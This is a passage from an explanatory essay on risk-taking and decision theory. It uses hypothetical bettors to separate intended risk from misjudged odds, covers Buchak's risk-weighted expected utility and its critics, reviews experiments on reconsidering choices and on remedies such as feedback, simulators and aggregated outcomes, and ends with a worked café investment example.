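A friend then tells Clara and David the true odds. Clara stops paying for the bet because it is now worthless to her. David already knew the odds, so he keeps betting. Intended risk is the risk a person would accept with correct probabilities and the same attitudes, so only David intended the risk he took.

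A researcher can't tell them apart from their choices alone, because both accept any fee below €13 and refuse any fee above it, and their choices would still match if the stake were €20 or €500. The researcher has to ask what they believe or see how they respond to the true odds. Even that response can mislead, because Clara may keep playing if she doesn't trust the figure or thinks it doesn't apply to her, as a driver may when hearing the average accident rate.

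Many people probably resemble both Clara and David. Someone who puts the chance of losing at 0.47 and has a slightly raised weighting curve (δ = 1.15, γ = 1) would also pay about €13, but would still pay about €7 after learning the true odds. Just under half of the original price came from misjudging the odds.

Errors can also make people take less risk than they intend. Someone with linear utility who thinks the chance of losing is 0.565 will demand €13 to take the bet. If the bookmaker offers €10, they will turn down a bet they would gladly take if they knew the odds.

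The Nottingham quiz experiment implies that Ben's and Anna's confidence differs by about as much as Clara's error of 6.5 percentage points, but it doesn't show that bolder people are the ones who are wrong.

### Is David making a mistake?

The definition of intended risk treats David's decision weight as part of his attitude to risk. Many expected utility theorists would object that a rational person weights outcomes by their probabilities. On their view, David's extra weight on winning is an error, and he should pay nothing rather than €13.

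*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) shows what this view means for giving advice. Decision analysts ask people simple questions about gambles, infer their utilities from the answers, and then use expected utility to recommend a choice in a harder problem. One method asks for the sure sum that is as good as a gamble (its certainty equivalent), and another asks for the chance of winning that makes a gamble as good as a sure sum. The two methods should give the same utilities, but they differ systematically. Bleichrodt and colleagues attribute the differences to probability weighting and loss aversion, and they use estimates from prospect theory to correct the answers for both. In their experiment, the correction eliminated the discrepancies. They recommend using the corrected utilities when an analyst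 can't resolve the biases by talking them over with the person.

Suppose David values an even chance of €100 the same as a sure €56.50. An analyst who doesn't correct for how he weights probabilities would infer that €56.50 has half the utility of €100 for him, so his utility curve must bend upward. An analyst who knows that he gives winning a weight of 0.565 would find that his utility is linear, and would advise him not to pay anything for the even-money bet.

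The analyst needs David's own weighting curve. If the analyst assumed the typical curve, which gives an even chance a weight of about 0.42, David's utility would appear to bend upward even more, with an exponent of about 1.52 instead of 1.21, and the advice would become bolder. Correcting for the average person's weighting can therefore make the advice worse for an unusually bold person.

The economist Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation*, questions whether there is a true preference to recover, arguing that the concepts of "true preference" and "bias" have no empirical grounding. He notes that Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed their method to deal with inconsistent survey answers, whereas later researchers have used similar methods to help people avoid supposed mistakes in their private lives. An analyst has to choose one set of utilities to calculate anything, but that doesn't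 show that David is wrong to pay for his bet.

### Buchak's defence of risk attitudes

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in her book *Risk and Rationality* that people like David can be fully rational. In her risk-weighted expected utility theory, a person has utilities, probabilities and also a risk function r, which describes how much the person cares about better and worse possibilities within a gamble. If the outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, the value of a gamble is

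u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

where p₂ is the chance of getting at least x₂, p₃ is the chance of getting at least x₃, and so on. The formula starts from the worst outcome, which the person is sure to reach or exceed. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that much. For David's bet, this gives −€100 + 0.565 × €200 = €13.

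This is the formula of rank-dependent utility, with one risk function in place of the weighting curve. Economists use rank-dependent utility to describe what people do, while Buchak uses her version to say what a rational person may do. In an interview on Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape*, she calls people "risk avoidant" if they give more weight to the bottom part of a gamble and "risk inclined" if they give more weight to the top. She considers both fully rational.

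She uses coffee to explain why utility alone isn't enough. One person wants a single cup and has no use for a second. Another likes every cup as much as the last but gives the worse outcome of a coin flip two-thirds of the weight. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. The flip is worth half a cup to the first person, because a second cup adds nothing, and two-thirds of a cup to the second, because the chance of getting none counts for more. Expected utility theorists have to explain both choices by the same kind of utility curve, although the two people have quite different reasons.

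The risk function also permits combinations of choices that no utility curve allows. Buchak offered Carroll a 10% chance of $5 million or an 11% chance of $1 million, and then a choice between these two options:

- $1 million for certain
- an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing

Most people prefer the 10% chance of $5 million in the first choice and the certain $1 million in the second. If nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference requires 0.10 × u($5 million) to be greater than 0.11 × u($1 million), and the second requires it to be smaller. Someone who gives the worst 1% of a gamble a weight of 0.02 can consistently have both preferences. (Carroll took the gamble in both cases, which expected utility allows.)

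Buchak applies the same idea to Rabin's puzzle about small bets. If the worse half of a coin flip gets a weight of three-quarters, a bet that wins $110 or loses $100 is worth −$47.50, so the person turns it down. A bet that wins $6 million or loses $1,000 is still worth about $1.5 million, so the person can refuse the small bet and accept the large one.

### Objections to Buchak's theory

The main objection is that decision weights violate independence, an axiom of expected utility. According to this axiom, someone who prefers option A to option B should also prefer a coin flip that gives A on heads to one that gives B on heads, if both pay the same on tails. Suppose David's risk function follows the weighting formula with a δ of 1.3 and a γ of 1. It gives a 50% chance a weight of about 0.565 and a 25% chance a weight of about 0.302. He then values a 50% chance of €100 at about €56.50 and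 prefers it to a sure €55.

Now suppose he gets to make this choice only if a coin lands heads, and gets nothing if it lands tails. Before the flip, the plan to take the €55 gives him a 50% chance of €55, which is worth €31.09 to him. The plan to gamble gives him a 25% chance of €100, worth €30.23. So he plans to take the €55, but once the coin lands heads, he would rather gamble.

This reversal can cost him money. David would pay up to about 86 cents before the flip to commit to the €55. For the same reason, he would pay to choose before learning how the coin lands, even though waiting would give him more information for free. Buchak acknowledges in the interview that people who maximise expected utility always want to decide with more information. Critics see it as a sign of irrationality that someone like David sometimes doesn't.

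Buchak answers the argument for independence by saying that a person may care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as its worst outcome, its best outcome and how the chances are spread between them. On this view, David has a reason to treat the two situations differently, because the €55 is only one possible outcome of a gamble before the flip but a guaranteed sum after heads. A defender can add that David isn't forced to lose money, because he can foresee his later choice and plan around it. But he still has to pay to commit himself in advance or accept a plan he likes less, a problem that a person who maximises expected utility never faces.

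Critics also appeal to the long run. If David plays the even-money bet a hundred times and pays €10 each time, he will lose €1,000 on average and has only about a 14% chance of coming out ahead. Buchak accepts this reasoning for repeated gambles such as poker hands, where losses and gains average out, but points out that it doesn't apply to a choice people make once, such as which job to take or whom to marry.

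Her theory doesn't commit David to the hundred bets either. If he considers them as a single package, the package is about €850 worse than not playing under the same risk function. But each bet looks worth taking when he considers it alone. A person who decides on a hundred bets separately can therefore end up with a series that they would have refused at the start.

Buchak's theory defends only weights that reflect what a person cares about. If David gives winning extra weight because he has misread the size of the prize, or because the bookmaker's advertisement keeps his attention on the prize, he may reject that weight once he notices this. So it matters whether people stand by their choices after reconsidering them.

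### What people do when they can reconsider

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, which determined how much they could spend per year from age 65. At age 35, they could choose a safe investment or a risky one, and the risky one led to another choice at 50 between a safer and a riskier option. The students saw the same investments in seven formats. For example, one showed two rounds of chance, and another showed only the final outcomes and their probabilities. A person who follows expected utility theory should make the same choice in every format.

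The computer then showed students pairs of their own answers that conflicted and let them change one answer, both or neither. It also showed them pairs that already agreed, as a check on whether students changed answers simply because they were asked. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the procedure. They resolved 46.0% of the conflicts but revised only 1.9% of the pairs that agreed. Over the two sessions, the share of possible conflicts that occurred fell from 22.4% to 8.4%.

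One kind of conflict was about as common at the end (14.2%) as at the start (13.9%). Some students chose differently at 50 depending on whether they had turned down a safe investment at 35, even though the options at 50 were identical. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some people may really want their choices to depend on what they have given up.

When the students changed an answer, they said in 45.7% of cases that they had made a mistake, and in another 38.4% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take both explanations as support for the principle behind the revision. But students whose wishes changed may have intended the risk they first chose, so their revisions may not be corrections of errors.

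Reconsidering their choices led the students to take slightly more risk. In the choices at 50, the share who took the riskier option rose by about 0.37 percentage points with each stage of the procedure, or 1.5 points over a session. But when Benjamin and colleagues estimated risk aversion and random error separately, they found no systematic change in average risk aversion, while the variance of the errors fell by about 70%.

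These results are consistent because the average student was only mildly risk-averse and was estimated to prefer the riskier option in most of the gambles. A mistake would therefore usually be a cautious choice, and correcting it would make the student look bolder. In gambles where most people prefer the safe option, correcting mistakes would usually make people look more cautious. So the direction of revisions can depend on the gambles as well as on people's attitudes.

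Becoming more consistent also doesn't have to change how much risk someone takes. If David decided to follow expected utility, he could stop paying €13 for the even-money bet. Or he could keep paying it, decide that large wins are especially valuable to him, and adjust his other choices to fit an upward-bending utility curve. Both would remove the inconsistency, but only the first would suggest that he had been taking too much risk.

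### Do people want to follow the axioms?

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested more directly whether people regard violations of the axioms as errors. They showed 110 participants, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University, simple versions of six axioms, with coloured circles standing for lotteries. Participants could let each axiom determine a relevant choice or choose for themselves. They also saw "control" axioms that implied the opposite choices. Participants selected the real axioms about 85% of the time and the control axioms about 10% of the time.

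Participants then chose between lotteries that often lead people to violate the axioms. If their choices violated an axiom they had selected, the computer showed them the conflict. They could change their lottery choices, give up the axiom, do both or leave everything as it was. All of these decisions could affect their payment. Across the six axioms, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%.

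David's weights conflict with only some of the axioms. He never chooses a plainly worse gamble, and his preferences are never circular. The results for independence are the most relevant to him, and they differ from the average. The table includes a second experiment, in which Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence with 500 people online. The rows don't add up to 100% because some people made other changes.

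| Axiom | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an unchosen option doesn't change the choice | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Preferences don't go round in a circle | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Never choose a plainly worse gamble | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

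The online participants were as likely to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence itself. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data and found that people were significantly more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom than its opposite for only two of the six axioms, those in the first two rows of the table. They repeated the experiment for the axiom in the first row with 451 new participants and confirmed the result. They found no evidence that people see violations of independence as mistakes.

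This result fits Buchak's view, but it doesn't prove that people who violate independence have good reasons. Participants also left about half of the conflicts over plainly worse gambles unresolved, and hardly anyone would defend choosing worse chances. Some participants may not have understood the conflict, and Bayle and colleagues suggest that violations are harder to recognise when an axiom involves mixtures of lotteries. Others may have been tired, since in a version of the experiment with more conflicts to review, participants left 33% of the first conflicts they saw unresolved and 65% of the last.

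Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the control axioms had made the real ones look more attractive by comparison. They removed the controls and let people revise all their choices, including those that broke no axiom. They also showed what both lotteries would pay for each possible random number, so that people could see when they might regret a choice. For example, participants chose between these two lotteries:

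| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Lottery A has better overall chances. Both lotteries pay €30 20% of the time, but A pays nothing 38% of the time, compared with 42% for B. Someone might still choose B because, in the last column, they would not want to get nothing from A and know that B would have paid €30.

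Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the axiom, and as intentional if the person kept the violation and rejected the axiom. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. They didn't test the general independence axiom, but they did test branch independence, a related axiom that decision weights can also violate. Here too, significantly more people violated the axiom intentionally than by mistake. They also report that Humphrey and Kruse (2024, 2025) gave participants arguments against their earlier choices and found that many kept those choices.

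None of these experiments shows that risk seekers in particular regret the risks they take. Benjamin and colleagues average the results for cautious and bold students together. Nielsen and Rehbeck say their experiment can't show whether revised choices were more or less risk-averse, because they picked the lotteries to produce as many violations as possible. To answer the question, researchers would have to let risk seekers and other people reconsider the same gambles and compare how the two groups' choices change.

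### Why accepted risks are often worse than they looked

Even people whose estimates are right on average can take risks they don't intend. Suppose a bet has a 0.30 chance of losing, and people are equally likely to estimate that chance as 0.20, 0.30 or 0.40. Anna accepts bets if she thinks the chance of losing is at most 0.25, while Ben accepts up to 0.35. Anna takes the bet only when her estimate is 0.20, so she takes a third of such bets and underestimates the chance of losing by 0.10 on each one she takes. Ben takes the bet when his estimate is 0.20 or 0.30, so he takes two-thirds of them and underestimates the chance of losing by an average of 0.05 on those he takes.

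The same kind of selection can fill a survey of business founders with optimists, and it often means that the bidder who most overestimated an item's value wins the auction. A researcher who asks people about the risks they have taken will therefore find that they underestimated those risks, whether or not they are risk seekers. In this example, the cautious person's error is twice as large as the risk seeker's.

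Anna also takes more risk than she intends, while Ben takes less. If they both knew the true chance was 0.30, Anna would refuse all of these bets and Ben would accept all of them. Ben's errors make him miss a third of the bets he wants.

This result depends on which bets people come across. Suppose Anna and Ben each see 30 bets with a true loss chance of 0.20, 30 with 0.30 and 30 with 0.40. Their estimates are again equally likely to be 0.10 too low, correct or 0.10 too high. The table compares the bets they would take if they knew the true chances with the bets they actually take.

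| True chance of losing | Anna intends | Anna takes | Ben intends | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All bets | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Average chance of losing | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Ben and Anna both take as many bets as they intend, but they miss some good ones and take some bad ones instead because each misjudges bets close to their own limit. If most of the bets on offer had a true loss chance of 0.40, Ben would take unintended risks but Anna would not. Risk seekers may therefore get into more trouble where many bets are just beyond what they would knowingly accept. They would also take more unintended risks if their estimates were less precise than other people's, even if they were right on average.

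If Ben really did tend to underestimate danger, and all his estimates were 0.10 lower, he would take 80 of the 90 bets instead of 60, including 20 that he would refuse if he knew the odds. To distinguish this bias from selection, researchers need his estimates for the bets he refuses as well as for those he takes. Across all 90 bets, his estimates would average 0.10 too low with the bias, but would be correct on average if his errors were only random.

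## What helps people take the risk they mean to take?

A remedy has to address the cause of a person's choice. Learning the true odds stops Clara from paying for the even-money bet, but it doesn't change David's choice, because he already knew them. People may believe the wrong probability, misread a description of a gamble, judge one gamble at a time when they will face many, or dwell on a single outcome. Most experiments on remedies for these problems report average effects across all participants, who were often too cautious to begin with, so a remedy that made them bolder may not help a risk seeker.

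### Wrong beliefs

In *Overbidding in Independant Private-Values Auctions and Misperception of Probabilities*, Armantier and Treich (2006) corrected people's beliefs and measured the effect on their choices. In their auction, two people each learn what a prize is worth to them, from $0 to $11, and secretly bid a whole number of dollars. The higher bidder gets the prize and pays their own bid. A low bid is riskier because it wins less often but leaves a larger profit when it does. People in such auctions usually bid more than a risk-neutral person would, and economists have often attributed this to risk aversion.

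In the experiment, 80 participants each played 15 rounds. In every round, they chose a bid for each possible value of the prize and then predicted their chance of winning with each of six bids. In each pair, the person with the more accurate prediction earned $4. After each round, half the participants saw only the two bids and their own profit. The other half also saw their predictions next to the true chances, which the researchers calculated from the other participants' bids.

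Without this feedback, people greatly underestimated their chances of winning. They thought a $3 bid would win 20% of the time and a $5 bid 45% of the time, while the true figures were 47% and 74%. If all their estimates had been too low by the same proportion, their best bid would have stayed the same. But they believed that raising the bid from $3 to $5 would more than double their chance of winning, when it raised the true chance by only about 56%, so they overestimated the relative benefit of bidding more.

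With feedback, people's predictions were almost unbiased by the last three rounds. Their bids also adjusted, but more slowly. For a prize worth $11, a risk-neutral person would bid $5, and the average bid in those rounds was $5.29 with feedback and $6.57 without it. Feedback led people to take the risk of bidding lower because some of their apparent caution had been pessimism. When Armantier and Treich accounted for people's stated beliefs and for differences between people, their estimate of the utility exponent rose from 0.4 to 0.8, closer to the risk-neutral value of 1.

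Bidders who got no feedback on their predictions still saw how each of their auctions ended, but they predicted no better after 15 rounds, and for small bids they became even more pessimistic. One auction shows only whether a bid beat one opponent, whereas the feedback showed how often it would beat the other bidders in the room. The same kind of feedback should make someone who is too optimistic, like Clara, more cautious, but the auction can't confirm this because its bidders were mostly too pessimistic.

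*Changing Gambling Behavior through Experiential Learning* (Abel, Cole and Zia, 2021) reports a field experiment in South Africa on the lottery, a gamble that people may find too attractive. Participants rolled one die until they got a six, and then two dice until they got two sixes. The researchers then told them that winning the national lottery jackpot was as likely as rolling nine sixes with nine dice, about one chance in ten million. Participants who had needed many attempts to roll two sixes played the lottery significantly less than a control group, but those who had needed few played more.

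Everyone heard the same odds, so what each person learned depended on luck. About a quarter of people will roll a double six within ten attempts, and another quarter will need more than 50. Learning from experience can therefore make some people more willing to take a bad gamble.

### Misread descriptions

Accurate descriptions of a risk often give investors little sense of what it means. Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013) tested a simulator that draws possible returns one at a time and adds each to a chart. Compared with people who learned about a stock fund in other ways, people who used the simulator saw the fund as less risky, felt better informed and invested more in it.

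*Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2015) tested whether using a simulator changes which investments people choose. The researchers offered 105 students five products. One guaranteed a 3.6% return, one followed a stock index with an average return of 8.2%, and three followed the index but protected most or all of the investment. The students read a description and chose a product, then drew 130 random returns and chose again. After the simulation, 35% switched to a riskier product and 16% to a safer one.

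So on average, people took more risk. Bradbury and colleagues also report that the simulation improved people's probability judgments and that, on average, they did not regret taking more risk. These findings are better evidence than the switch to riskier choices that people had moved closer to the risk they intended, since a riskier choice is not always a better one.

The effect may be fragile. A follow-up, *How Persistent are the Effects of Experience Sampling on Investor Behavior?* (2017), concludes that simulations seem to change how people perceive risk in the short term but not how they invest over longer periods. *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?* (Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff, 2024) found no general effect in four studies, in which 3,804 people repeatedly divided money between a stock and a safe deposit. In the first study, people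 who used a simulator put an average of 53% into the stock, and people without help put in 52%. The simulator didn't change how risky the stock seemed either.

Lejarraga and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiments may have worked because people made a single decision and didn't see results as they went along. But the simulator didn't affect even the first investment people made after using it, which counts against this explanation. Another possibility is that their studies quoted quarterly returns, which look smaller than yearly ones.

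Their second study gave the stock a 2% chance in each round of losing about 70% of its value, which made the deposit the better choice on average. Newcomers who read a description put 47% into the stock, while those who used the simulator put in 56%. A description can state the effect of a rare disaster, but someone using a simulator may stop before seeing one. Bradbury and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring 130 draws. If a risk seeker already neglects rare losses, a short simulation could make that neglect worse.

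Charts can also change how much people gamble. Bancilhon, Liu and Ottley (2020), in *Let's Gamble*, had 300 people price 25 gambles. One group read the probabilities as text, and the others also saw them as a pie chart, a bar, a circle, a triangle or an array of small icons. The median price was 1.7% below expected value with text alone and equal to it with icons. It was 5% above expected value with circles and even higher with triangles, so these two charts made people bolder, perhaps because people are poor at judging areas.

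The differences were small, and a price equal to expected value doesn't prove that someone understands the gamble. Every group overpaid for long shots and underpaid for near-certainties, and these errors can cancel out in a median. A risk-averse person who understood an icon array perfectly would still price a gamble below its expected value.

Practice with dice had no consistent effect on risky choices in Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025, *Experimental methods*). The 97 students made risky choices, practised for 24 unpaid rounds with a 20-sided die, and then chose again. Their choices did not shift systematically in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, where they picked one of five gambles, they moved slightly towards riskier ones, but the shift was of borderline statistical significance.

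In the two tasks that used choice lists like Holt and Laury's, students who made more mistakes in recording their practice results ended up more cautious. They may have chosen the safer option because they were unsure how the task worked, rather than because practice corrected their choices. The experiment also had no group that repeated the choices without practising, so it can't separate learning from the effect of being asked twice.

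### Judging one gamble at a time

People often face many similar gambles but decide on each one separately. Webb and Shu (2017), in *Is broad bracketing always better?*, tested what happens when people see the combined results instead. In one test, people chose between a sure $3 and a favourable gamble of 90 rounds. Each round had a 10% chance of paying $0.75 and a 90% chance of losing a cent, for an average total gain of about $6. People either read this description or saw a chart of the possible totals and their probabilities.

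Webb and Shu also used unfavourable gambles, which lost about $4 on average and were offered against a sure loss of $2, and gambles that could only lose, which lost about $7 on average and were offered against a sure loss of $4. Some versions multiplied all the amounts by ten. In the first experiment, the same 144 people saw both formats. The second experiment added a third format, in which coloured dots showed every play without adding up the results, and each of the 291 participants was assigned to one format. The table shows how often people chose the gamble.

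| Gamble | First experiment, words | First experiment, totals | Second experiment, words | Second experiment, dots | Second experiment, totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 34% | 72% | 63% | 53% | 78% |
| Unfavourable | 42% | 8% | 42% | 45% | 12% |
| Losses only | 43% | 11% | 37% | 41% | 10% |

Seeing the totals made people more willing to take favourable gambles and more cautious about the others. In the first experiment, perceived risk also fell for the favourable gambles and rose for the rest. This remedy is promising for risk seekers because it discourages bad gambles without discouraging good ones. The dots, which reminded people that the gamble would repeat, had no significant effect compared with words alone, so people needed someone to work out the totals for them. But the first experiment paid only ten people, each for one choice about a favourable gamble, so the caution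 about losses comes from hypothetical choices.

People can badly misjudge the total outcome of many gambles. *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (Rabin and Bazerman, 2019) describes an experiment by Benartzi and Thaler in which students could play 150 gambles with an average total gain of $6. The chance of losing money overall was 1 in 300, but the students' average estimate was 1 in 4, and only 49% accepted. After seeing a picture of the possible totals, 90% accepted.

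Rabin and Bazerman conclude that people should ignore risk in most decisions with modest stakes and choose whatever pays best on average. Over a lifetime of such decisions, the gains and losses will largely cancel out. By this rule, people should turn down most extended warranties, which pay out only about 20% of what customers spend on them. They should also refuse to pay for extra risk, so David should stop buying the even-money bet.

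They also warn against being cautious in some decisions and bold in others. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, people make two choices at once:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people take the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they reject together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case.

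Rabin and Bazerman acknowledge that the advice has limits. Caution makes sense when a loss would change someone's life, or when many risks depend on the same event, because the losses then come all at once. They also accept that someone who would otherwise worry through a whole holiday might reasonably buy car-rental insurance. Buchak points out that adding up gambles can't settle a choice that a person makes only once.

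### Dwelling on one outcome

If David gives winning a weight of 0.565 because he keeps thinking about the €100 he could win, telling him that the chance is 50% won't help. A more suitable remedy would be to have him think about the loss for as long as the win, for example by writing down what he would do after each. The evidence that optimists look more at the better payoff makes this plausible, but those experiments did not redirect anyone's attention.

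Webb and Shu's second experiment comes closer. They asked people how important the chance of losing money had been in each decision. People who saw the totals gave it less importance for favourable gambles and more for the others. But the chart also showed how likely an overall loss was, so the change may be due to better information as well as redirected attention. To separate the two, researchers could give everyone the same probabilities and totals, vary only which outcome they thought about, and check that their probability estimates stayed the same.

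Sellers already draw buyers' attention to outcomes and away from their probabilities. In *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, Rabin and Bazerman describe how one of them asked a phone company representative how likely he was to need insurance for his internal wiring. She didn't know, but told him that customers who needed repairs were glad to have it. An answer like this keeps a buyer thinking about the bad outcome, just as a lottery advertisement keeps a buyer thinking about the jackpot. Rabin and Bazerman suggest thinking about what a loss would stop someone from buying or doing, instead of how it would feel. This may calm a cautious person, and it could make a loss more real to someone who rarely thinks about losing, but they don't test this advice.

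### Working through one decision

Suppose a friend asks Ben to put €20,000 into a new café. If the café is still open in three years, Ben will get €50,000, a gain of €30,000. If it closes, he will lose the €20,000. A four-step procedure can help him find out whether he wants to take this risk.

**People can write down the probability before deciding what they want.** Ben writes that the café has a 60% chance of surviving before he asks himself whether he wants to invest, to try to keep his wishes out of the estimate. This step is inferred from experiments on wishful thinking, which show that the consequences of an event can distort what people see. It may do little if Ben already loves the idea, so he could also ask someone with no stake in the café for an estimate.

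People can compare their estimate of the odds with a base rate. Ben learns that about one in three new cafés in his city lasts three years, so he needs reasons for a higher figure. His friend has run a café before and has a cheap lease, so Ben settles on 42%. The case for this step also rests on inference. Its weak point is the choice of comparison group. Cafés with experienced owners may do better than cafés in general, but an optimist can keep narrowing the group until the number looks good.

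**Compute the break-even probability.** This is the chance of success at which the investment neither gains nor loses on average:

break-even probability = possible loss / (possible loss + possible gain)

The café's break-even probability is 20,000/50,000, or 40%. At Ben's first estimate of 60%, the investment would gain €10,000 on average. At the base rate of one-third it would lose about €3,300, and at 42% it would gain €1,000. Ben can now see that nearly all of the apparent profit came from his first estimate. Webb and Shu's results support doing such arithmetic for people, although they tested combined totals, not break-even probabilities.

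The break-even figure is the limit for someone who is risk-neutral, and Ben's may differ. If he values money in proportion to its amount and his boldness comes from a raised weighting curve (δ = 1.5, γ = 1), he would invest at any chance above 31%. Anna would need 48% if her δ is 0.73, the value that could explain her ticket price. At 42%, Ben would invest and Anna would refuse, and each would be taking the risk they intend. If €20,000 is all Ben has, he should also ask whether he would keep the same limit for a loss that size.

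**Checking past estimates by type of decision.** Ben looks up 20 earlier business ideas that he had given about a 60% chance, and finds that nine succeeded, or 45%, which is close to his revised estimate. But with only 20 cases, his true success rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 65%. The list should include ideas he turned down, because the ones he accepted would tend to do worse than he estimated even if his estimates were right on average. He should also keep business ideas separate from other risks, since his record with cafés is weak evidence of how well he judges a river.

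The auction experiment is the closest test of this last step, and it supports comparing predictions with the truth. But the bidders had an easier task than Ben because they saw the true probabilities after every round. Ben sees only successes and failures, and he needs many of them to estimate the probabilities.

Ben needs the record because he can't tell from being a risk seeker how far off his estimates are, or even in which direction. Skipping the record and lowering every estimate would be quicker, but if he took 15 points off his 42%, he would get 27%, which is below his limit of 31%, and he would turn down an investment he wants. In the Nottingham quiz, bolder people were more confident, but most people were underconfident on easy questions. Errors in people's estimates can also affect whether they are labeled risk-seeking or risk-averse. The auction bidders looked risk-averse partly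 because they had underestimated their chances.
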